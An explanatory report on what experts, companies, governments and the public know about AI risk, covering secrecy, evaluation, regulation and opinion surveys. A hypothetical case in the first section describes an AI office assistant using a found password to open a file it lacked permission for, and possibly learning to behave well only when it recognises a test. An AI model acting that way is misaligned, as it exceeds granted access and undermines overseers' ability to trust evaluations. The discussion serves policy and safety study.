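# What scientists, policymakers and the public understand about AI risk, and how secrecy in AI development hampers regulation

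## What experts, companies and governments each know about AI

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the systems that companies build on them. A single general-purpose model can write, translate, program and analyse images, whereas older AI programs mostly did one job. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside inspection of AI companies, defines frontier models as those no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of capability tests. The companies that train such models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called developers. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research that grew out of a 2023 summit of governments. Few organisations can spend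 that much, so few outsiders can check a developer's work by repeating it.

Several governments now regulate AI companies or are trying to, and most of the facts they need originate inside those companies. The companies understand some of these facts well but keep them private, and are themselves puzzled by others.

### How a model is made, and which facts each stage produces

A model is a very large network of adjustable numbers, called weights. A computer repeatedly shows the network examples, measures its mistakes and changes the weights to reduce those mistakes. The model gets its abilities from this process, rather than from people writing them in by hand.

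To build a model, staff and contractors first gather text, images and audio from across the internet, remove duplicates and filter out some of the harmful material. What they include and leave out matters for safety. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which filtering the training data kept models from acquiring knowledge about biological threats. Companies usually limit what they share about their training data.

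In pre-training, the next stage, the network works through billions or trillions of examples. A language model learns to predict the next word. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Pre-training produces two numbers of interest to governments. The first is the amount of computation, because some laws impose duties above a set amount, called a "compute threshold". The second is the loss, which measures how badly the model still predicts text when pre-training ends. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's loss figures over time. Kaplan (2026) replied in December with Anthropic's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and remarked that labs rarely share such data.

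A pre-trained model has broad knowledge but often doesn't behave as its developers want. In post-training, they refine its behaviour, often by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs they want and penalises the rest. They alternate between training and testing until they are satisfied with the results. A test of what a model can do, or how it tends to behave, is called an evaluation. Developers report a selection of the results in a system card, usually published with the model. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* disclosed that the company's Astra model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity on OpenAI's own scale, meaning that with the right tools and access, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

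Interpreting evaluations takes some skill. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties, treats a single attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound on what it can do. Some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a dangerous level, but a high score on them does not prove that it has. The company then considers further evidence, such as attacks by expert testers, before reaching an overall judgement. Even with a complete table of scores, a reader would therefore not know how the developer weighed them.

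Before anyone can use the model, the developer connects it to other software, such as a chat window and filters that block certain requests, and perhaps gives it access to the web or a computer. This adds safeguards and permissions to the facts that can be known about the system. The first users are often the developer's own staff, and using a model only inside the company is called internal deployment. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) sorts the facts about such use into capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* identifies three quantities that outsiders cannot work out for themselves: how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the actions of its AI agents, and how the company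 divides its computing power.

Internal use can also reveal problems that a developer's tests missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave staff limited access to a model trained for long-running tasks, then paused access after seeing failures that its existing pre-release evaluations had not caught. The company used those failures to build new evaluations.

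Outsiders can learn more about an AI system once it is released. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, note that user reports, analysis by researchers, press coverage and scrutiny by competitors provide information about a product on the market whether or not its maker cooperates. But the developer still has the most information, because it runs the monitoring. Under OpenAI's framework, automated monitoring, an employee, a user, a regulator or the press can alert the company to a possible safety incident. Company staff then investigate, make the first judgement about whether the event counts as an incident, and assess whether the law requires a report.

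Bengio and colleagues find that the public and policymakers (legislators, ministers, regulators and their staff) generally know little about how most advanced models are developed, safeguarded, evaluated and deployed. Developers differ in how much of this information they publish, and some are very open.

### Three gaps that look alike

The complaint that "governments do not understand AI" can refer to a difference in beliefs about risk, an information asymmetry, or scientific uncertainty. People with different beliefs about risk disagree about how likely or how bad some harm is, even when they have the same evidence. In an information asymmetry, one party to a decision knows relevant facts that the other does not. Scientific uncertainty covers what nobody knows yet, including the developer.

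In a hypothetical case, a developer is testing a new model as an office assistant. In each of 200 simulated tasks, the model encounters a file it has no permission to open, and it should stop and report the obstacle. In 12 of the runs, it instead finds a password elsewhere on the system and opens the file. The test team records this in a memo, but no law obliges the company to share it, and the regulator continues to assume that the model respects permissions. This difference between what the company knows and what the regulator knows is an information asymmetry.

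Meanwhile the company's engineers search the training data for the cause and find nothing obvious. They retrain the model against the behaviour and repeat the test, and the model now opens the file in 2 runs out of 200. It may have learned to respect permissions, or it may have learned to recognise this sort of test and behave well only there. Both explanations fit the result, and the engineers have no way to choose between them. Because this uncertainty is scientific, a regulator working in the same office would know no more than they do.

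Then the company sends everything to the regulator, who shows it to an outside scientist and a minister. The scientist is alarmed because a fault that nobody can explain, and that retraining did not fully remove, could turn up in a stronger model with access to a bank's systems. The minister sees a laboratory exercise in which nobody lost anything and the failure rate fell from 6 percent to 1 percent, and does not want to delay a product that hospitals are waiting for. They have the same information but hold different beliefs about the risk.

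Disclosure can quickly give regulators information that companies already have, but it doesn't help engineers with questions nobody has answered. Those questions need research, for instance into tests that a model cannot distinguish from real work. Scientists and ministers need to explain things to each other, because scientists may know as little about the consequences of delay as ministers do about why a 1 percent failure rate can matter. Explanation may not bring them to agreement. If they agree on how large the risk is but differ on how much risk is worth running, the question is political, and more evidence will not settle it.

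A remedy achieves little if it does not address why information is missing. A reporting law cannot make a company explain what it does not itself understand, and a grant for safety research does not make a company release documents it is withholding.

In practice, these gaps make each other worse. Bengio and colleagues point out that low transparency makes it harder for independent researchers to study these models, so secrecy can prolong ignorance about them. Sometimes information is missing because the company never ran the test. It then has no result to disclose, though a week's work might have given both the company and outsiders the answer.

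All of the gaps appear in two reports that METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published on 5 November 2026 after Anthropic had given it extensive non-public data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) assessed how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic had the right to redact confidential material, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the details could help other developers. Readers therefore have METR's main conclusions but only part of the evidence behind them. Even full publication would have left some questions open, because much of the redacted evidence allowed several plausible readings and researchers at both organisations were significantly unsure how to combine it.

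In the companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted Anthropic's view that the risk of catastrophe from its models as of mid-July was low. But it disagreed about the company's early-warning threshold, which it thought those models had plausibly already crossed. METR had read a private version of the risk report, so the disagreement seems to come from different judgements of similar material and probably has little to do with lack of access.

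### Why regulating AI is hard for governments

Secrecy is one difficulty among several. Bengio and colleagues describe ten challenges for policymakers and group them under four headings.

The report lists gaps in scientific understanding first. Training targets capture only part of what developers want, researchers often cannot trace why an input led to a particular output, and test results do not reliably predict behaviour in use. In one of the report's examples, language models that researchers had fine-tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their scores on standard tests still stayed close to those of more reliable models. The report appeared in February 2026. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*,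 an update from METR, that the abilities that matter for AI research were growing quickly and getting harder to measure.

The paper lists undisclosed training data as an information asymmetry, along with development costs that rule out independent replication. It also states that leading companies have internal systems more capable than any the public can use.

Market failures can leave harms unaddressed even when people know how to prevent them. When the harm from a model falls on third parties, its developer has less reason to pay for preventing it, and a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival. Liability is also unclear when something goes wrong. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement of what AI researchers around the world agree needs study, observes that the research community had predicted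 some prominent incidents of the past year and had known for years how to mitigate them. Market incentives alone did not prevent these incidents.

The last heading covers institutional design and coordination. Models improve from month to month, while major laws take years. Applications in medicine, finance and education rely on a handful of models, so a fault in one can spread widely. A system built in one country may also cause harm in another.

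This section is mainly about information asymmetries. It also covers scientific gaps, because the two are easily confused. Together they produce what Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma, the choice between acting on weak evidence and waiting for strong evidence that may come too late. The section discusses market failures and institutional limits where they help explain why a company stays silent or an agency cannot use the information it receives. The list has no separate heading for plain disagreement about risk. The closest it comes is a remark that some institutions may not yet fully appreciate the scale of recent advances.

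### The four steps of ordinary regulation

According to Kwon and Casper, an agency normally determines whether an activity falls under the law, then compels disclosure, assesses compliance and enforces the requirements.

In most industries, regulators can easily tell which businesses a law covers. A food inspector, for example, can find restaurants by walking down the street. But an agency cannot tell from outside whether a company has trained a model above a compute threshold, so it needs information from inside the company to determine whether a law with such a threshold applies.

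An information asymmetry does its harm most directly at the step where regulators try to obtain information. In the invented case, an agency with the power to demand test results would have had the memo if it had known to ask for it, or if the law had required the company to send it unprompted.

Judging whether a model complies with a rule takes scientific evidence as well as documents. If the rule is that a model must respect permissions, for example, someone has to set an acceptable failure rate to determine whether a model that breaks them in 2 out of 200 runs complies. Someone also has to show that the test results reflect how the model behaves outside the test. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers cannot yet give robust, quantified assurances that an AI system will avoid a particular harmful behaviour.

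To fine a company or issue an order against it, a regulator needs evidence that will stand up to challenge and officials who think the danger justifies acting. The disagreement between the scientist and the minister matters here, because a regulator with every document and a clear breach may still decide to leave the company alone. According to Kwon and Casper's account of systems that never leave the company, the process more often fails much earlier, because an agency cannot request documents from a developer that it does not know the law covers.

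## How AI researchers and the public differ on the risks

The scientist and the minister in the invented case judged the danger differently from the same test results. Pollsters have measured similar differences among thousands of AI researchers and members of the public. Their figures seem to conflict, largely because each team asked different questions of different people. In one survey, half of the researchers put the chance that AI causes human extinction, or something comparably bad, at 5 percent or more. In another, only 3 percent of researchers named existential risk, meaning a catastrophe that humanity would not survive or recover from, as their greatest worry.

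### What American adults and AI experts told Pew

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, surveyed 5,410 US adults in August 2024 and 1,013 AI experts between August and October that year, asking both groups many of the same questions. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) compares their answers.

To find experts, Pew Research Center listed everyone who had presented or published at any of 21 AI conferences in 2023 and 2024, then kept those who lived in the United States and confirmed that their work or research related to AI. The conferences listed in Pew's *Methodology* include NeurIPS (a leading machine-learning meeting), the AI in Finance Summit New York, and a conference on fairness and accountability, so an "expert" might train models, sell them to banks, or study their effects on society.

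The table shows the percentage of each group that gave each answer. "Highly concerned" means extremely or very concerned. The predictions cover the next 20 years.

| Answer | AI experts | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the US | 56 | 17 |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47 | 11 |
| AI is more likely to benefit than harm me | 76 | 24 |
| AI will have a positive effect on how people do their jobs | 73 | 23 |
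| AI will lead to fewer jobs | 39 | 64 |
| Highly concerned about job losses | 25 | 56 |
| Highly concerned about less connection between people | 37 | 57 |
| Highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information | 70 | 66 |
| Highly concerned about biased decisions | 55 | 55 |
| AI will have a negative effect on elections | 61 | 50 |
| Want more control over how AI is used in their lives | 57 | 55 |

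AI experts and the public differ most on whether AI will do good overall and on how it will affect work. Many adults who are not optimistic about AI expect mixed effects or are unsure. According to Pew Research Center's *Public and expert predictions for AI's next 20 years*, 35 percent of adults expected AI to harm the country, 33 percent expected equal amounts of good and harm, and 16 percent were unsure. A third of adults could not say whether AI would help or hurt them personally, compared with 9 percent of experts.

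The gap on jobs also depends on which occupation Pew asked about. Among both experts and the public, 73 percent expected fewer jobs for cashiers and about 60 percent expected fewer for journalists. Experts were more likely than the public to expect losses among truck drivers (62 percent against 33) and lawyers (38 against 23), while the public was more pessimistic about teachers' jobs. So experts expected losses in particular occupations but did not, on the whole, expect total employment to fall.

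In *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (2025), a chapter of the same study, McClain and colleagues found that experts and the public were both strongly concerned about inaccurate information, impersonation and misuse of personal data. Experts were far more hopeful than the public about AI in general, but no less worried about false information. A person can expect a technology to do more good than harm and still think that some of the harm will be serious.

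Other researchers have found this mixture to be common. Bao, Calice and Brossard surveyed 2,352 AI scientists and grouped them by how much risk and benefit they saw in AI. About 41 percent saw a lot of both, compared with 21 percent of the public. A question that asks only whether people feel positive or negative about AI would not show this.

### What researchers name as their one greatest worry

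*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reviews that survey and others before presenting a new one. The team, at University College London, emailed people who had posted AI papers on a website where researchers share work before peer review. Their survey ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024 and yielded 4,260 responses for analysis, about three-quarters of them from people at universities and research organisations.

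Like Pew, they found a large gap on benefits. Only 9 percent of the researchers thought that AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28 percent of the British public in a 2023 poll by the Office for National Statistics. The gap on harms was much smaller. From a list of possible negative effects, both groups most often chose disinformation, use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime. The comparison is loose because the researchers worked in 92 countries, while the public poll covered only Britain and took place a year earlier.

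The best-known result comes from the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of the 3,718 people who answered, 10.6 percent named malicious use, 9.9 percent misuse, 8.8 percent misinformation and 7.1 percent the effect on jobs. Roughly 126 people, or 3.4 percent, named existential risk. O'Donovan and colleagues treat this as a corrective to the prominence of long-term, speculative risks in media and policy.

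The figure shows that few researchers put extinction first, but it trails other worries by less than it might seem, since none got more than 11 percent. The result also depends on how the team sorted the answers, which they did by hand, assigning each answer up to three of 51 categories. Existential risk was counted separately from alignment and control, which concerns whether AI systems will do what people want (4.0 percent), advanced AI (2.0), unspecified fears about safety (1.6) and the loss of human agency (1.0). Together these five categories could cover as much as 12 percent of responses, or less if some answers fell into two of them. At 12 percent, a broad "dangers of advanced AI" category would rank slightly ahead of malicious use. However, malicious use could also be part of a broader category. O'Donovan and colleagues found that nearly 25 percent of answers mentioned malicious use,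 misuse, overuse or uncritical use.

Karanam, the team's main coder, acknowledged in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3 percent figure "doesn’t tell the full story", because a larger group worried about controlling or aligning future AI. Karanam also noticed that few of those who worried about misuse described a specific case. A researcher thinking of an engineered pandemic and another thinking of fake product reviews could both have written "bad actors", and the team would have counted them together.

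Researchers' concerns also varied with whether they thought artificial general intelligence, or AGI, was inevitable. In the sample, 51 percent agreed that it was. The survey did not define AGI, but the term usually means AI that can match people at most kinds of mental work. Among those who thought AGI inevitable, 5 percent worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1 percent of those who did not. Those who did not were more likely to worry about hype.

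### How likely researchers think a catastrophe is

The 5 percent figure comes from AI Impacts, a research organisation that surveys people who publish at major AI conferences. Its *FAQ* lists surveys in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In the 2023 survey, which 2,778 researchers took part in, half of the respondents put the probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species at 5 percent or more.

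The survey's answers are now mainly of historical interest, but the argument they started is still useful. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was invited to take part but declined after reading the questions. He explained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of the questions were written from the perspective of people who already see AI as an existential threat. To answer some of them, respondents had to assume that someone will eventually build a machine that can outperform humans at every task, which not every researcher accepts. Dietterich thought almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion.

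The objection is strongest for questions that assume such a machine will be built. A researcher might see a 50 percent chance that anyone ever builds one, and a 10 percent chance of disaster if someone does. That researcher should answer 10 percent when the question assumes the machine and 5 percent when it doesn't. Both answers are honest, but a headline that reports the 10 percent without the assumption doubles the researcher's estimate of the risk.

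Dietterich also doubted that most respondents had analyzed the risk carefully. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part and later regretted it, complained that the questions did not specify how extinction would happen. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied that it is worth knowing whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should include the question. Her reply seems right. The 5 percent figure shows that many researchers did not dismiss the possibility, but it is weak evidence of how likely extinction is.

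*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study had 272 participants from 37 countries and ran in three rounds between September and November 2025. It covered 24 kinds of risk, from discrimination to AI-enabled weapons. For each risk they felt qualified to judge, participants divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic.

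The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as they were. The highest averages were 21.5 percent for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, 21 percent for weapons and cyberattacks, and 18 percent for the concentration of power. When the panel assumed that governments and companies would make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, the first two averages fell to 12 percent and the third to 11 percent, and no risk fell below 5 percent.

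These numbers are far higher than those from AI Impacts and cover a much shorter period, but the threshold for "catastrophic" here is much lower than extinction. More than a million deaths would count, as would more than $100 billion in financial losses or a harm such as a global collapse of democracy. The researchers first set the financial threshold at $10 billion but raised it because some AI-related risks already cause more damage than that every year. They acknowledge that the thresholds may not represent equally severe harms. An expert who gave cyberattacks a 20 percent chance of catastrophe might have been thinking only of financial losses.

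Saeri and colleagues compare their results with forecasting tournaments that used a threshold of 800 million deaths, where estimates for 2030 ranged from 0.01 to 0.35 percent. The difference is partly due to the definition. It may also be partly due to who was asked, since earlier research has found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher odds than "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. The estimates for the 18 risks cannot be added up into an overall chance of disaster, because the risks overlap and the panel did not estimate how likely it was that at least one of them would happen.

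Participants also disagreed more than the averages show. Their estimates of typical harm were fairly close, but they gave very different probabilities for the catastrophic level. Saeri and colleagues found more disagreement over risks with no track record, such as AI systems pursuing goals their makers did not intend, than over familiar ones such as cybercrime.

Every participant also picked the three risks that concerned them most. After months of reading each other's reasoning, the panel of specialists still had no common view about what to worry about first. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8 percent, followed by concentration of power (23.5 percent) and disinformation and influence (22.1 percent). Loss of a shared sense of reality and dangerous capabilities tied at 21.6 percent. If everyone had picked three of the 24 risks at random, each risk would have got 12.5 percent,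 so even the most popular choice was picked only about twice as often as expected by chance.

### How one person can give both answers

A researcher might be almost certain that AI-generated misinformation will damage elections in the next few years, and also think there is a 5 percent chance that AI will wipe out humanity this century. This researcher would tell a pollster that the probability of extinction is 5 percent. If another pollster asked for their greatest worry, they may well say misinformation, since it is nearly certain and has already begun, and the two answers would be consistent.

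The second answer depends on what the researcher takes "worry" to mean. Someone who ranks risks by likelihood would name misinformation, which is much more likely than extinction. Someone who ranks them by expected deaths would name extinction, because a 5 percent chance of eight billion deaths is 400 million expected deaths. Others might name the problem they work on, or the one they think somebody could fix. When the question is open, the pollster doesn't find out how each respondent chose.

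Suppose 100 researchers all think like this one. Their median estimate for extinction would be 5 percent in a survey of probabilities, but in an open-ended survey about what worries them most, all of them would answer "misinformation" and none would name extinction.

The reverse can also happen. In another group of 100 people, suppose that 97 think extinction is impossible, while the other three think it has a 50 percent chance of happening and worry about nothing else. The median probability is zero, yet 3 percent name extinction as their greatest worry. The share of people who name a risk is therefore a poor guide to how likely the group thinks it is. The 3 percent from University College London is a share of people and the 5 percent from AI Impacts is a probability, so the difference between them is meaningless.

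The Delphi study shows a similar effect in real data. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use ranked 8th among the panel's top concerns but 20th for severity. This may be partly because participants rated severity only in their own areas but could choose their top three concerns from the whole list. Saeri and colleagues suggest that participants may also have cared about things the severity scale left out.

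O’Donovan and colleagues object to asking researchers for probabilities at all. They argue that it treats researchers as if they had privileged access to the future, and hides how uncertain and varied their opinions are. They have a point, since a bare "5 percent" doesn't include the reasons behind it. But asking for a single worry also loses information. If every researcher ranked extinction second, none of them would mention it. A government deciding how much to spend on preventing an unlikely disaster needs at least a rough estimate of the odds, which a list of people's main worries doesn't provide.

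### Why experts disagree with each other

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for beliefs that could explain the different estimates. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's probability of an AI catastrophe.) Most of the 111 respondents had written machine-learning papers, and the rest included graduate students, engineers and AI safety researchers. They rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly".

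Among all respondents, 77 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least a fifth must have agreed with both statements, which is consistent if they think the danger is real but exaggerated. Two pollsters who each asked only one of these questions could easily report opposite findings from the same group of people.

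The beliefs tended to fall into two groups. In the first, AI is a controllable tool, future systems will have no goals of their own, people can switch them off, and warnings of catastrophe are exaggerated. In the second, AI may become an uncontrollable agent that develops a drive to preserve itself. People with the first set of beliefs tended to want AGI sooner.

They also tended to know less about AI safety research. Field asked how well respondents knew certain terms, including "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. About 63 percent had at most heard of it. Field also asked about "scalable oversight", which means methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Of the respondents who knew that idea at least fairly well, 15 percent thought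 we can always just turn AI off, compared with 41 percent of the rest.

Field suggests, based on this, that scepticism about AI safety may owe more to unfamiliarity than to real disagreement, but the evidence is thin. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the idea that catastrophic risks are overstated was 0.23, so one accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in the other. The direction of cause is also unclear, because people who are already worried have more reason to read the safety literature. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from an AI safety fellowship programme that also funded the survey. The most worried respondents knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning, so a sceptic could argue that unfamiliarity explains their worry instead.

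The survey also tested whether arguments change minds. Respondents read one of four short texts, chosen at random, and then rated the statements again. Three dealt with dangerous technology: a piece by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, an older essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy, and a dramatic near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, for comparison, was a news article that did not mention extinction. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but by too little for Field to rule out chance. Only 87 people got that far, split among the four texts, so the test could have missed a modest effect. It also did not measure the effect of a long conversation or a course. Still, the result is some evidence against the idea that reading one short essay would bring experts into agreement.

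Learning more about AI might not by itself end economists' disagreement about its effects. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked several groups for forecasts and then analyzed why the experts' forecasts differed. The experts disagreed mostly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how fast AI would improve. Two economists could therefore accept the same forecast of AI progress and still expect very different futures.

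Experts' views also vary with where they work. In Pew's survey, 60 percent of experts at universities had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, against 39 percent of those at private companies. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers in firms were more likely to think the public worries too much about AI's risks. The surveys cannot distinguish between several possible explanations. Working for a company may make people more trusting, trusting people may be more willing to work there, and company researchers may have seen safety work that outsiders have not. In the last case, part of the disagreement would come from unequal access to information.

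The difference between men and women was larger still on some questions. Among Pew's experts, 63 percent of men and 36 percent of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country. Weighting men and women equally would have lowered the overall figure from 56 percent to about 50 percent.

### Who counts as an expert, and who replies

All these teams had to decide whom to invite, and most invitees did not take part. The table gives approximate numbers and includes an earlier comparison of experts and voters, *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024).

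| Survey | Whom the team looked for | Invited | Took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | People at 21 varied AI conferences, US only | 7,933 | 1,013 (13%) |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | Authors of recent AI papers, worldwide | 99,516 | 4,260 (4%) |
| AI Impacts in 2023, as reported by Scientific American | Authors at leading AI conferences and journals | about 20,000 | 2,778 (14%) |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues | Authors at three top machine-learning conferences | 8,000 | 120 (1.5%) |
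| Field | Mostly machine-learning authors, plus some safety researchers | 1,090 | 111 (10%) |
| Saeri and colleagues | People who work on or study AI's harms | 826 by traceable routes | 163 of those (20%); 272 in all |

The 4 percent figure counts only the responses that O'Donovan and colleagues analysed. The 7.6 percent response rate they report matches a count of everyone who started the survey.

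A low response rate makes a survey's results less certain, because the people who reply may differ from those who don't, and nobody knows by how much. Pew can adjust its public sample to match the population by age, education, party and other traits. No equivalent statistics exist for AI experts, so Pew left their answers unweighted and says they represent only the people who responded. The public sample has a low response rate too. About 91 percent of the panel members whom Pew contacted took part, but the rate is 3 percent when it includes everyone who had earlier declined to join the panel or dropped out of it.

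Self-selection could push the results either way. Both Field and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who worry about AI may be keener to answer questions about its dangers. Dietterich, a critic, refused to take part, so his views weren't counted. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at the company Hugging Face, ignored the AI Impacts invitation because she doesn't usually answer emails from strangers asking her to do more work. She suspected that busy senior people would be missing from the survey, and pointed out that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics, where researchers concentrate on harms such as discrimination. Pew included two of those conferences.

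The choice of expert matters most in the Delphi study. To qualify, participants needed at least two years in a relevant role, such as a job in an AI lab or a safety organisation, or at least three substantive research contributions on AI governance and risk. Some nominated themselves through a public form. Such people probably know more about AI's harms than a typical machine-learning author does, which is a reason to trust the 10 percent figures. But they probably also went into the field because they were already alarmed, and that makes the figures less reliable.

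### Which group is more worried?

Whether experts or the public worry more about AI depends on the risk and on which experts are being compared. People who say experts worry more usually have extinction in mind. Others say the public worries more because it understands the technology less.

The public is more worried than AI experts on most of the broad questions. In Pew's survey, 51 percent of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 15 percent of experts. Adults were also more likely to think AI will cause "major harm to humans" within 20 years (35 percent, compared with 20 percent of experts), and 46 percent of experts called this unlikely. The question did not define major harm, so respondents could have been thinking of deadly accidents, mass unemployment or extinction.

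In a 2024 comparison, Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked 120 experts and 400 registered US voters to rate 18 specific scenarios. Voters rated the risks as more likely and more damaging than experts did. Both groups generally rated threats to humanity's existence as less likely than economic or ethical harms, but more damaging. Voters stood out most for their fear of deliberate misuse, such as terrorists with AI weapons. The researchers could not tell whether voters were too alarmed or experts too relaxed. With only 120 experts from 8,000 invitations, the result would be weak evidence on its own, but it agrees with Pew's.

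On several questions, experts were as worried as the public or more so. They were more likely to expect AI to harm elections (61 percent of experts and 50 percent of the public) and the news people get (56 and 51 percent), and far more likely to expect truck drivers to lose work. The two groups were about equally worried about inaccurate information and bias. Ignorance of the technology is therefore a poor general explanation for public worry.

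The claim that experts are more worried has more support if "expert" means somebody who studies AI's dangers. In Field's survey, academics and industry staff leaned slightly towards agreeing that catastrophic risks are overstated, averaging 3.3 and 3.6 on a five-point scale. Safety researchers averaged 1.6, close to strong disagreement, although there were only about ten of them. The Delphi panel's estimates also support this narrower claim. But neither study included the public. The panel's 21 percent can't be compared directly with Pew's 35 percent, because the first is the probability of a defined event within five years and the second is the share of people who think an undefined one is likely within 20.

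A fair comparison requires asking everyone the same question, with the same definition and deadline. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a recent round of a regular survey that did this. AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public estimated how likely AI is to directly cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 percent of the world's population. They also estimated the likelihood of the same death toll from any cause, so readers can separate fear of AI from general pessimism.

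The age of the answers is another reason for caution. Although the London paper appeared in March 2026, the London team and Pew collected their answers in 2024, about two years before METR reported the rapid gains. In Field's survey, published in 2025, 42 percent agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, a belief that may be harder to defend now. Field notes that the release of ChatGPT alone changed researchers' expectations considerably.

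### What both groups want done

AI experts and the public agree more about regulation than about the risks. About six in ten US adults and 56 percent of Pew's experts worried more that government regulation of AI would not go far enough than that it would go too far. Majorities of both Democrats and Republicans said the same. In addition, 59 percent of adults and 55 percent of experts had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly.

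Two-thirds of researchers in the London survey agreed that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for the systems' real-world effects. The Delphi panel assigned the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies, and rated users and the wider public as the most vulnerable.

Experts and the public agree less about particular policies. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that more than half of both voters and experts wanted international bodies to manage the risks of advanced AI, but voters were much keener than experts to slow its development. On economic policy, the experts surveyed by Karger and colleagues strongly preferred targeted help such as retraining workers. The public also supported retraining, along with a job guarantee and a universal basic income. That survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and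 included 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public, according to beSpacific's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*.

People may want more regulation but doubt that it will work. In Pew's survey, 62 percent of adults and 53 percent of experts had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively. One university expert told Pew's interviewers that regulation was very important, but that members of Congress at hearings on AI "don’t understand it at all".

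## What policymakers know and believe about AI risk

The expert who complained to Pew about members of Congress was voicing a common explanation for why governments have done so little about AI. Spelled out, it has three parts:

1. Scientists agree that advanced AI is dangerous.
2. Policymakers do not know this.
3. If policymakers knew, they would regulate it.

If all these claims are true, the main remedy is to brief politicians. Surveys of researchers support only a weak version of the claim about scientists. Many researchers take catastrophic risks seriously, but they disagree widely about how likely a catastrophe is and which risk matters most. The other two claims are about policymakers, whom pollsters have studied much less.

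### What officials tell pollsters

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 111 US national security practitioners. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, ran the survey between 30 April and 15 July 2026, with help from the Forecasting Research Institute. Eighty-seven percent of respondents were current or former US government employees, typically with about ten years of service, in places such as the Pentagon, the State Department, the White House and Congress.

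The team asked when "AGI-like" systems, meaning future AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains, would appear. The median answer was 2032, and 80 percent of respondents expected such systems by 2035. Most thought AI far beyond human level would follow within ten years, although twenty people said it would never come.

Respondents' median estimate of the chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years was 33 percent. About a quarter saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI will cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050, but most put the chance of extinction within 50 years below 1 percent.

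Some summaries of the survey overstate respondents' alarm. According to *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026), Tkeshelashvili said at the launch event that respondents were "very confident" that AI would escape human control within ten years. But the median estimate was 33 percent, so the typical respondent thought it probably would not. The report's foreword also states that a majority put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they find acceptable, but that majority is 61 percent of the 56 people who gave both figures, or about 34 of the 111 respondents.

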